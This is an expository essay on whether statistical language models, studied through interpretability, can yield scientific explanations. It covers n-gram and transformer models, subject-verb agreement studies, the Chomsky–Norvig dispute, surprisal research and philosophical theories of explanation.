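# Whether statistical language models can yield scientific explanations through interpretability

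## Language models and three things one might want explained

A statistical language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers build one by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of text. The largest models now write fluent prose, although nobody programmed rules of grammar into them. Critics since the linguist Noam Chomsky have objected that predicting text this well explains nothing. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model internally turns text into these probabilities, and it may supply the explanation those critics found missing. Whether it does depends a good deal on what one wants explained: the model itself, human language, or the part of the world that the training data describe.

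### From word counts to transformers

The simplest language model is a table of counts. To estimate how likely "want" is after "I", one counts the occurrences of "I want" in a collection of text and divides by the occurrences of "I":

P(want | I) = C(I want) / C(I)

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example using 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system from the last century that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. "I" occurs 2,533 times in those sentences and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33. A model made of such word-pair probabilities is called a bigram model. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, which is about 0.00003 for "I want English food".

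Even this small table contains different kinds of facts. A noun or an adjective usually follows "eat" because of English grammar. "Chinese" is about six times as likely as "English" to follow "want" because of what people in Berkeley wanted to eat, or at least what they asked this system about.

A longer window of two, three or four preceding words gives better predictions if there is enough text to fill the table, but most long strings of words never occur, however large the collection. Researchers usually compare two models by checking which assigns the higher probability to text that was in neither model's training data. The comparison does not depend on how the models arrive at their probabilities.

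Counting short word sequences isn't enough to reliably predict the form of English verbs. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right continuation is "are", because the verb agrees in number with "keys", the head of the subject. A bigram model uses only the word "cabinet", and after a singular noun "is" is normally more likely. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this fragment in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to introduce a test for neural networks. They call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor. Widening the window doesn't solve the problem in general, because any number of words can come between subject and verb. In one of their examples, ten words separate "building" from its verb "is".

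Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that is not limited to a fixed window of two or three words. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one widely studied family of models, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*. The list that a layer computes at a given token, for a given input, is called an activation. Each list had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

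Two kinds of component do the work inside a layer. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In simplified form, its output at position i is a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point,

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j  (for all j ≤ i)

where x_j is the list of numbers at position j, and the weight α_ij is large when the lists at the two positions match in a way that the head has come to pick out through training. A layer has several heads side by side. The other component, a feedforward network, transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to what was there before:

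new list = old list + attention output + feedforward output

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Training repeats this prediction many times, slightly adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine every step, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

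Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between positions, so it can at best approximate word-pair statistics, and it would do no better than the bigram model after "The keys to the cabinet". If a full transformer correctly predicts "are" because "keys" is plural, its attention heads must have moved information about "keys" to the end of the fragment. We can infer this from the architecture alone, but not which heads moved the information or what information they moved.

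### How models came to get "are" right

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. A network trained directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural erred in only 0.83 per cent of cases. The rate was that low partly because most sentences have no attractor; with one just before the verb, errors rose to around 6 per cent. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was too weak a signal for learning this kind of dependency.

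Transformers trained on nothing else have since learned subject-verb agreement, and Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked how in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*. They trained small transformers of 14 to 410 million weights, with ten runs per size, and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms at many points during training. For "is" and "are", the models went through distinct phases. At first they nearly always gave "is", the more common word, the higher probability, whatever came before it. Then they began to follow the nearest noun. "The keys" now led to "are", but a fragment like "The keys to the cabinet" still led to "is", and accuracy fell on fragments like "The key to the cabinets". After that, accuracy rose on every type of sentence. The average score across all sentence types mostly rises slowly and shows little of this.

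Trained models still handle subject-verb agreement somewhat unevenly. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, always did better with plural subjects than with singular ones, and did worse when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. A system that simply applied the textbook rule would show neither effect. Word frequency may contribute to the first, since the plural form of most English verbs is also the bare form and therefore more common.

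### Three targets

Suppose a trained model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". People who ask why may want different things explained.

One of them is why *this model* writes "are". Here the target of explanation is the model itself. Several processes would give the same output. The model might track the grammatical subject, go by the first noun in the sentence, or rely on a loose association between "keys" and "are" learned from its training text. Saying that it writes "are" because it predicts the next token only restates what the model does, when the question was about the causes inside it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the "Re-description Fallacy". A proper answer would identify the parts involved and how they work together to raise the probability of "are".

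Someone else may want to know why *English speakers* say "are", a question that predates the models. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) had people complete sentence fragments designed to cause agreement errors. After a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets", speakers often continued with "are". Readers show a related effect. They slow down at a verb that doesn't fit its subject, but according to *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), they slow down less when an attractor is present.

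People and models make similar mistakes on similar sentences, but without further evidence we can't assume that an explanation of one also explains the other. A half-trained model that makes a verb agree with the nearest noun may be using little more than word-pair statistics, as Michaelov and Arnett suggest, while a person who says "the key to the cabinets are" may have slipped for a different reason. The two also learned under very different conditions. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, note that current models train on up to trillions of tokens, thousands of times what a child typically hears. They argue that a model could explain what actually goes on in speakers only if it took in the same type of input as people, broadly predicted their behaviour, and had internals that corresponded in some meaningful way to mechanisms in the brain.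 They judge that current models fall short, but still think a model can teach linguists something, for instance that a pattern is learnable without a piece of innate knowledge that some theory declared necessary.

The two questions are also connected in the other direction. Anyone who describes the model as tracking "the number of the subject" is already using two terms from linguistics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes the general claim that anyone who wants to understand language in a brain or in a model has to use the constructs of linguistic theory or reinvent them.

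The remaining target is *the world that the training data describe*. The restaurant table, which hints that people in Berkeley like Chinese food, is a better example here than agreement, since we learn nothing about keys or cabinets from the model's choice of "are". Scientists now train models on data from many fields, and some of these are language models in everything except their subject matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), for example, applies interpretability methods to models of antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise intruders. A biologist who interprets such a model presumably hopes to learn about antibodies.

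Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show with a deliberately simple case why this is harder than it sounds. An imaginary researcher, Laura, has real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical ones. She first fits a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade, measured from the average)

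Each number in this model stands for something about the pupils. The 0.77 means that one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. Laura then trains a small neural network on all the attributes in the data. The mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9 (some of that gain must come from the extra attributes), but no single weight corresponds to anything about schools or pupils. A large weight in the middle of the network may raise, lower or barely change the predicted grade, depending on the other weights.

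Laura could study this network and find out exactly why it predicts a low grade for a particular pupil, but that would be knowledge about the network. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretable machine learning often conflates auditing a model with drawing inferences about the phenomenon, so readers can't tell which findings extend to the real world. To draw conclusions about pupils, Laura needs some reason to think that what the network has learned holds for them and isn't an accident of this data set. Even then, without further assumptions, she would know which things go together but not which cause which.

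### What opening the model adds

Much work on language models studies only their outputs. Michaelov and Arnett, for example, found their phases of learning from output probabilities alone. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical inputs and outputs may work differently, one relying on a robust general method and the other on a brittle shortcut. More test sentences can rule out particular shortcuts, but no finite list can rule out all of them. "The keys to the cabinet" rules out matching the verb to the nearest noun, and a sentence whose first noun isn't its subject would rule out matching it to the first noun.

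Interpretability adds a different kind of evidence, because researchers who have a model's weights can record every value it computes and change any of them. They might run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save the activation at "key" in some layer. Then they run it on "The keys to the cabinet", replace the activation at "keys" in that layer with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If "is" becomes more probable, the replacement affected the model's prediction of the verb. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable to see what else changes. Millière and Buckner tie it to a common philosophical account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists use the same logic with drugs and electrical stimulation, but they cannot record the activity of a whole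 brain or rerun the same thought with one value changed.

Full access to a language model does not by itself provide an understanding of it. One could write out the entire model as a single enormous formula, but as Millière and Buckner point out, the formula would be useless for explaining why the model did what it did in a specific case. Researchers have to find the few things among billions of numbers that matter for a given behaviour and describe what they do. Some train probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property such as grammatical number from the model's activations. Others look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce the behaviour. This work requires access to the weights and activations, which outsiders often lack for commercial models.

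### Narrower and wider senses of "mechanistic"

Much of this research is called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who used it from 2020 on, at first for work on image-recognition networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal workings from the then dominant method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a classification. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic that included Olah, gave the first explicit definition. They compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

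The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since taken on more meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, two of which are more about people than methods. Some speakers mean any work from a particular research community, which grew up around AI safety, and others mean interpretability in general. The other two uses are technical. The broad one covers any study of a model's internals, while the narrow one requires the study to uncover causal mechanisms that lead from input to output. Barez and colleagues use the narrow sense, requiring researchers to study internals and support causal claims with interventions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds, among other conditions, that the explanation must be falsifiable. In everyday use, the term is looser, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that researchers now often class probing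 as mechanistic, although probing is older than the label.

The difference between the technical senses of "mechanistic" matters a great deal for explanation. Suppose a probe can read "plural" from a model's activations at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". This is already a mechanistic finding in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it becomes one only when someone shows that changing those activations changes the verb the model predicts next.

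## The dispute over prediction and explanation

At a symposium on minds and machines in May 2011, held for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky what he thought of the turn towards probability and learning from massive amounts of data. Chomsky answered that applying statistics to language had brought some successes and a lot of failures. He said that work that ignored the structure of language succeeded only in a sense new to the history of science, which he called "approximating unanalyzed data". Language Log's *Keynote Panel* has the transcript.

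He said that someone could film bees swarming, run statistics on the videos, and predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. The scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to predict swarms. Someone could also film the leaves blowing about outside his office window and predict what happens next better than any physicist. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist in nature.

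Chomsky accepted some uses of statistics. In the 1950s he assumed that a listener could find the boundaries between words by tracking how predictable each next sound is, since predictability should drop where a word ends. His former student Charles Yang showed that in English this method finds syllables instead, but that it works much better with the added constraint that each word has one main stress. Chomsky approved of this combination of statistics and a known property of language.

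### Norvig's five points

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, wrote the best-known reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. In it, he attributes five claims to Chomsky and answers each. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make language systems work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities.

| Chomsky's claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. |
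| Modelling linguistic facts accurately is butterfly collecting; science looks for principles. | Science needs both facts and theories, and has mostly consisted of gathering facts. |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can understand billions of parameters one by one, but we can study where a model succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with data. |
| People do not pick their next word from a probability table. | True, but a listener has to work out what a speaker most likely meant from a noisy signal, and that is a problem of probability. |
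| Statistical models provably cannot learn language. | The proof concerns a task that no child faces. |

Some of these claims go beyond what Chomsky said that evening. The transcript contains nothing about models being incomprehensible, for instance. The linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken Chomsky's courses, nevertheless judged the reading "mostly accurate" in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*. The dispute about learnability concerns how children acquire language, and the rest of the charge doesn't depend on it. That rest comes to a short argument:

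1. A statistical language model only fits data.
2. Fitting data is not explaining.
3. The model cannot be understood.
4. Therefore it adds nothing to science.

### Does a language model only fit data?

In 1957 Chomsky compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but he assumed that no English speaker had encountered either string, or any part of them. A model that only stored frequencies would therefore give both a probability of zero.

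Statistical models have long avoided this by smoothing, which means reserving some probability for what the training text happens not to contain. The crudest way is to add one to every count. If V is the number of different words, the probability of b after a becomes

P(b | a) = (C(a b) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books from 1800 to 1954, so that the training text could not include Chomsky's sentence. The model made the grammatical string about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Fernando Pereira had earlier obtained a ratio of 200,000 with a model that also sorted words into categories, and so could use examples of other adjectives in front of other nouns.

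These ratios refute the claim that statistics cannot tell the two strings apart, but they are weaker evidence about grammar. Both strings are extremely improbable compared with a sentence like "Effective green products sell well". Norvig counts it in the models' favour that they capture this difference, since a theory that only classifies strings as grammatical or ungrammatical cannot. But each probability reflects grammar, sense and word frequency together, so we can't tell from it alone how much grammar contributed.

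Chomsky's better argument concerned subject-verb agreement. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" but "She never, ever, ever fiddles around", however many times they repeat "ever". A Markov chain, a model that moves among a fixed number of states word by word, cannot match the verb to its subject once there are more repetitions than states. Norvig accepts this limit, which also makes a word-pair table fail on "The keys to the cabinet". He denies that it applies to all probabilistic models, because some assign probabilities to the rules that build phrases from words, and these models can link a verb to its subject at any distance.

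Critics of current models often repeat the old argument without this restriction. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald call the result the "String Statistics Strawman". These critics argue that language is a system that generates sentences from structures, while language models, like Markov chains, learn from the statistics of strings. They say such statistics have been known since 1957 to be too weak to characterise such a system, and conclude that language models do not model language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the models learn from strings but say the conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner's input doesn't limit what it can represent. People learn to speak from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a given network has learned. Futrell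 and Mahowald cite one in which networks learned to turn statements into questions by a rule about word order, and a later one in which networks trained on the same data with a different objective learned a rule about sentence structure.

A high score on a grammar test may not show that a language model has learned sentence structure. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, inspected the subject-verb agreement sentences in BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In two thirds of them, the verb comes directly after its subject. The rest have a noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb still always agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get every item right by following the rule "agree with the leftmost noun", without using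 sentence structure. The objection that a model "only fits data" is false if it means that the model can only reproduce strings it has seen. It may be true of some models and some constructions if it means that the model relies on surface patterns where a speaker relies on structure, but this is hard to determine from outputs alone.

### Fitting, describing and explaining

Bees are an awkward example for Chomsky. In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, Liberman reviewed the research on them. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, took up the subject because a distinguished colleague had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch did not believe this, because he knew from the field how bees respond to flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each day of a 25-day life. In 2005, researchers glued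 radar transponders to bees to find out how well they follow the directions in another bee's dance. They could track only 17 bees and would presumably have welcomed a huge library of recordings.

Liberman agrees with Chomsky that science aims above all at explanation. He objects that Chomsky ties this to a separate claim about method, that observing things in their natural state is not the way to reach explanations. A reader of the blog brought up Johannes Kepler, who extracted the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's tables of observations. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Isaac Newton later explained why with his law of gravitation. So even if fitting data is never explaining, it does not follow that it "adds nothing to science", because it can supply the regularity that somebody else explains.

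Norvig also tried to show that scientists in practice care mainly about accurate modelling. He went through an issue of *Science*, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged every item to be more about accuracy than insight. He admits that this classification was his own, and an article on better electrodes for light-emitting diodes is weak evidence about what linguists should want.

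His small worked examples are more useful. One is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which he compares with letter counts from a trillion words of English. The probability that a word contains "ie" is 0.0177, and for "ei" it is 0.0046. The bare rule "I before E" is therefore right in this share of cases:

0.0177 / (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 0.793

The full rule needs the counts split by whether a C comes first. "Cie" has a probability of 0.0014 and "cei" 0.0005; after any other letter or none, "ie" has 0.0163 and "ei" 0.0041. (Norvig's table prints 0.163, but his sum uses 0.0163, which is also what remains when one subtracts 0.0014 from 0.0177.) The full rule is right for "cei" and for "ie" elsewhere:

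(0.0005 + 0.0163) / (0.0005 + 0.0163 + 0.0014 + 0.0041) = 0.753

The exception in "I before E except after C" makes the rule less accurate, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber words like "receive". Anyone who prefers the full rule because it sounds like a principle prefers a false rule. But Norvig also points out that an accurate model may not give insight. A table of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate than either rule but would give no concise insight into spelling. Such insight would require a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

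He gets a different lesson from the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. The number of handshakes among n justices can be found in three ways. Each justice shakes hands with n − 1 others, which counts every handshake twice, so the number is n(n − 1)/2. One can also go through the justices by seniority and count only each one's handshakes with more junior colleagues, which gives the sum of (i − 1) for i from 1 to n. Or one can look it up in a table that lists 0 for one justice, 1 for two, 3 for three, and so on up to 36 for nine.

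Norvig says that these are three statements of the same theory, since they give the same number for every possible n, and that we can prefer a formula to the table only for reasons other than the theory itself. One such reason is that the formulas still work if Congress adds a tenth justice (the answer is 45). Another is that the reasoning behind n(n − 1)/2 is easy to adapt to two hockey teams whose players shake hands only with their opponents. Chomsky's side would say that these advantages are what make something an explanation, so the example doesn't show that only fit matters. A language model is like the formulas in that it gives answers for new cases, here sentences that nobody has written before, but it comes with no statement of why those answers are right.

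### Two cultures of statistics

Norvig took half his title from an essay by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box. Inputs x go in, responses y come out, and a statistician may want to predict future responses or to learn how nature connects the two. Breiman thought that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to a "data modelling" culture. They begin by assuming a form for what is in the box,

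response = f(predictors, random noise, parameters)

and then estimate the parameters from data. The straight line that the imaginary researcher Laura fitted to pupils' grades is a model of this kind. The other 2 per cent, along with many people outside statistics, belonged to an "algorithmic" culture. They treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any procedure that predicts y from x, and judge it by its accuracy on new data. Language models come from this culture, and Norvig suspects that it is what Chomsky dislikes most.

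Breiman belonged to the 2 per cent, and his case against the majority is partly about explanation. Conclusions from a fitted equation are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", he wrote, so readers will draw false conclusions from a readable equation that imitates nature badly. Several readable equations may also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations typically come within one per cent of the lowest error while differing on which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same event. He found it in neural networks too. When he trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Interpreting a single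 trained network may therefore be an unreliable way to learn about the world.

Breiman also thought that more accurate models are usually harder to interpret. He gave decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave "forests" of a hundred trees that vote on the answer an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On one data set of handwritten or printed letters, the forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent. His advice was to go for accuracy first and "then try to understand why". Chomsky's charge applies to people who pursue accuracy but don't go on to seek that understanding.

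Confusion between the two goals also runs the other way. According to Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, researchers in many fields use statistics almost only for causal explanation, and assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The usual breakdown of a model's expected squared error on new cases shows why it need not:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

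Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and variance is the error from estimating the model's parameters on a limited sample. A true theory has no bias, but if it has many parameters and the sample is small, its variance can be so large that a simpler, false model predicts better.

### Are language models theories?

The dispute resumed when language models became fluent. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), which had circulated as a manuscript since 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi claims that the models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's tradition has produced. He argues that they learned grammar without the innate principles that tradition had called necessary, and that they make predictions precise enough to test.

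To show how fitting can amount to theorising, he imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. The physicist writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

Then the physicist fits α to measurements. A value near 1 favours the first law and a value near 0 the second, so estimating a parameter has decided between two theories. Training a language model does the same, according to Piantadosi, over a vastly larger space of theories that nobody wrote down beforehand. He admits that this makes the winner hard to read. The same equation can look like this:

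F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator is r² written in another form, and a little algebra restores the readable expression. There is no such easy step with billions of parameters, but he thinks "the theory is certainly in there".

Kodner and colleagues reply that the physicist got both candidate laws from classical mechanics, and that fitting α is only a tool for choosing between them. They offer their own comparison with the problem of predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another. No general formula gives these paths, and neural networks can now predict them quite well, but nobody takes this as a reason to replace mechanics with a neural network.

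In their main comparison, Kodner and colleagues liken language models to Ptolemy's astronomy and linguistic theory to that of Copernicus. Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre of the planetary system and had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger one. With enough circles, tuned planet by planet, his system fitted the observations better than Copernicus's sun-centred theory did when it first appeared, but Copernicus was closer to the truth. Linguistic theory predicts text less well than language models do, but it explains why "she walks" is grammatical and "she walk" is not. The verb must agree with its subject in person and number, and a noun's position in the sentence's structure determines whether it is the subject. The theory also predicts that no language will have a verb that always agrees with the third noun in the sentence.

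The comparison, like Shmueli's distinction, supports the claim that a model can fit data without explaining it, but not the claim that the model cannot be understood. Astronomers fully understood Ptolemy's system, but the planets do not move as it describes. Similarly, a complete account of how a language model chooses "are" could still be wrong about how English speakers choose it. Kodner and colleagues say that the models would fall short as explanations even if researchers could probe them perfectly.

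Chomsky also objects that the models can accommodate anything. He compares them to a physicist's two-word theory that covers all the facts, "Anything goes". Piantadosi answers that a trained model carries out one specific computation, and that even before training, architectures differ in what they learn easily. Transformers learn syntax better than older networks that are just as powerful in principle. That seems right, but if the specific computation is the theory, somebody has to describe it.

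Researchers' positions do not always match their school. Writing as a generative linguist, Chesi (2025) partly supports Piantadosi's critique in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*. Futrell and Mahowald, who regularly work with language models, say that the models do not replace linguistic theories and have not matched them as explanatory descriptions. They would rather use the models as biologists use laboratory animals, studying one system closely to form hypotheses about another.

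### A test case: surprisal and reading times

The study of reading has an unusually direct link between prediction and a human measurement. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | context)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In the Berkeley restaurant sentences, "want" after "I" has a surprisal of about 1.6 bits. According to Surprisal Theory, the higher a word's surprisal, the harder it is to process and so the longer it takes to read. The data broadly support this, and language models have become the standard source of the probabilities.

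Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) complain in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that this success has replaced the search for an explanation. When John Hale proposed the idea in 2001, the probabilities came from a parser, a program that assigns grammatical structures to a sentence word by word. Its surprisal values rested on a claim about which structures readers consider, but a large language model produces such values without any claim of that kind.

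They compared three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, to show that models are not interchangeable. They used 3,085 sentences in which people had filled in a missing word, usually the last. The models' final probabilities correlated moderately with people's choices, at best 0.45, and those of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated with each other at 0.92. Then they decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, to see which words the model would have predicted at that point. The probability of the words people chose rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but jumped at the end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In a second experiment, on other texts, most of Pythia's top predictions in early layers were scraps of code and punctuation, while GPT-2's were mostly words throughout.

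Part of this contrast may come from how the activations were decoded. Pythia uses one set of weights to turn words into activations and another to turn activations into words, whereas the other two models use the same set for both. Reading Pythia's early layers with its output weights could therefore produce gibberish regardless of what those layers encode, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute the pattern to this difference. The experiments provide better evidence that similar outputs can come from different processes than they do about what those processes are.

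Two other findings they discuss are harder to dismiss. In 2025 the maintainers of Natural Stories, a collection of reading times cited in over 120 papers, discovered that they had shifted the times by one word. Researchers who believed they were measuring the effort at one word had been measuring it at its neighbour, and surprisal had predicted the times well enough that nobody noticed. A theory of what happens at each word should have predicted the shifted times poorly.

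The other finding, which Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023, is that larger models predict text better but often predict reading times worse. If predicting text and explaining how people read were the same achievement, better text prediction should keep improving the fit to reading times. Oh and Tal Linzen have since argued that large models remember too much, and that limiting their memory would make them more like people. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues see this as just another round of adjusting models to fit the data. That seems too harsh, since a limit on memory is a claim about readers that experiments can test. But researchers reached that claim by asking why the fit got worse, not from the surprisal values alone.

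### Can the models be understood?

This leaves the claim that a statistical model cannot be understood. Being statistical is not the obstacle. As Norvig points out, Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model too, because physicists estimate its constant G from experiments with measurement error. It has one such number. A model that predicts each word from the previous two, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needs 100,000³ of them, a quadrillion. Yet having a great many parts doesn't rule out understanding either. The ideal gas law,

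P = N k T / V

gives the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k. It ignores what each molecule does, and offers an insight that following them one at a time would not.

Both sides of the dispute left open whether anything similar exists for language models. Piantadosi concedes that "we don't deeply understand how the representations these models create work". In 2023, Kodner and colleagues called research on the models' inner workings a step in the right direction, but said it could not keep up with ever larger models whose makers kept them closed. Norvig suggests studying where a model succeeds and fails, which relies only on its outputs.

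Some AI researchers doubt that a short account exists. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. The long failure to solve it shows that people could not write the rules unaided, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could find them in a network that already does the job, where researchers can measure and alter every step.

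Interpretability researchers try to replace an unreadable description of a language model with a short one, much as a little algebra simplifies Piantadosi's disguised equation. They then have to show that the short description matches what the model computes. If they can do this for the choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", then at least that much of the model can be understood.

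## What makes something a scientific explanation

Chomsky, Norvig and Piantadosi argued about whether language models explain anything without first agreeing on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have offered several definitions since the 1940s, and nearly all allow that a statement can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining why the bird looks or behaves as it does. The definitions differ over what such a description lacks, and therefore over what a researcher would have to find inside a language model to explain why it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

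### Deduction from laws

If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops for a moment before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, explain this with two sorts of statement. Some describe the circumstances, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. The others are general laws about how much glass and mercury expand when they warm up, and how poorly glass conducts heat. The glass expands first and leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Together the statements entail that the column will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that sound explanations in general have this form:

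C₁, …, Cₖ (circumstances)
L₁, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (what we want to explain)

The deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") sets four conditions for a scientific explanation. The description of what is being explained must follow logically from the statements that explain it, the derivation must need at least one law, the explanatory statements must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Requiring a law rules out accidental generalizations. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular gas expanded. But if every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, that doesn't explain why any one of them was.

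On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether one knew E before constructing the argument. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. This view is closer to Norvig's than to Chomsky's, but it requires predictions to be derived from laws, and a table of word counts contains none. Hempel and Oppenheim meant the account to cover linguistics too, and one of their examples is that northern France has many words for "bee" while the south has essentially one. In the north, Latin *apis* wore down to a single vowel, which was easy to misunderstand, so speakers adopted other words. The southern word came from the longer *apicula* and stayed clear enough to keep. The explanation relies on laws about how sounds decay and which words speakers abandon, though nobody can state them exactly.

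The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If its height is h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of its shadow is

s = h / tan θ

and this explains why the shadow is as long as it is. But the same law gives h = s · tan θ, so one can equally well deduce the height of the pole from its shadow. Nobody thinks a flagpole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Irrelevant premises are another problem. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them. It follows that he won't get pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

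Under the deductive account, explaining a model's preference for "are" requires little knowledge of its internals. Suppose it is a law that a certain model prefers the plural verb whenever the head of the subject is plural. "Keys" is plural, so a preference for "are" follows. A researcher could establish this law from outputs alone. GPT-2 makes some errors after nouns like "cabinet", so the law would be false of it, but Hempel later admitted statistical laws that make an outcome highly probable. Alternatively, the researcher could treat the weights as the circumstances and the network's equations as the laws, and deduce the exact probability of "are", which amounts to running the model. The flagpole problem also recurs, because one can infer from the model's preference for "are" that the subject was plural, but the preference is not why it was plural.

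### Unification

Kitcher (1981) argues in *Explanatory Unification* that a derivation explains if it belongs to the set of derivations that yields the most facts from the fewest patterns of argument. Newton's mechanics does well by this standard because the same method of calculation covers planets, tides and falling stones. The patterns must also limit what can be derived from them, or the theory "Anything goes" would unify everything. If someone asks why a language model writes "are", the answer "It predicts the next token" has the same defect, because it would fit "is" equally well.

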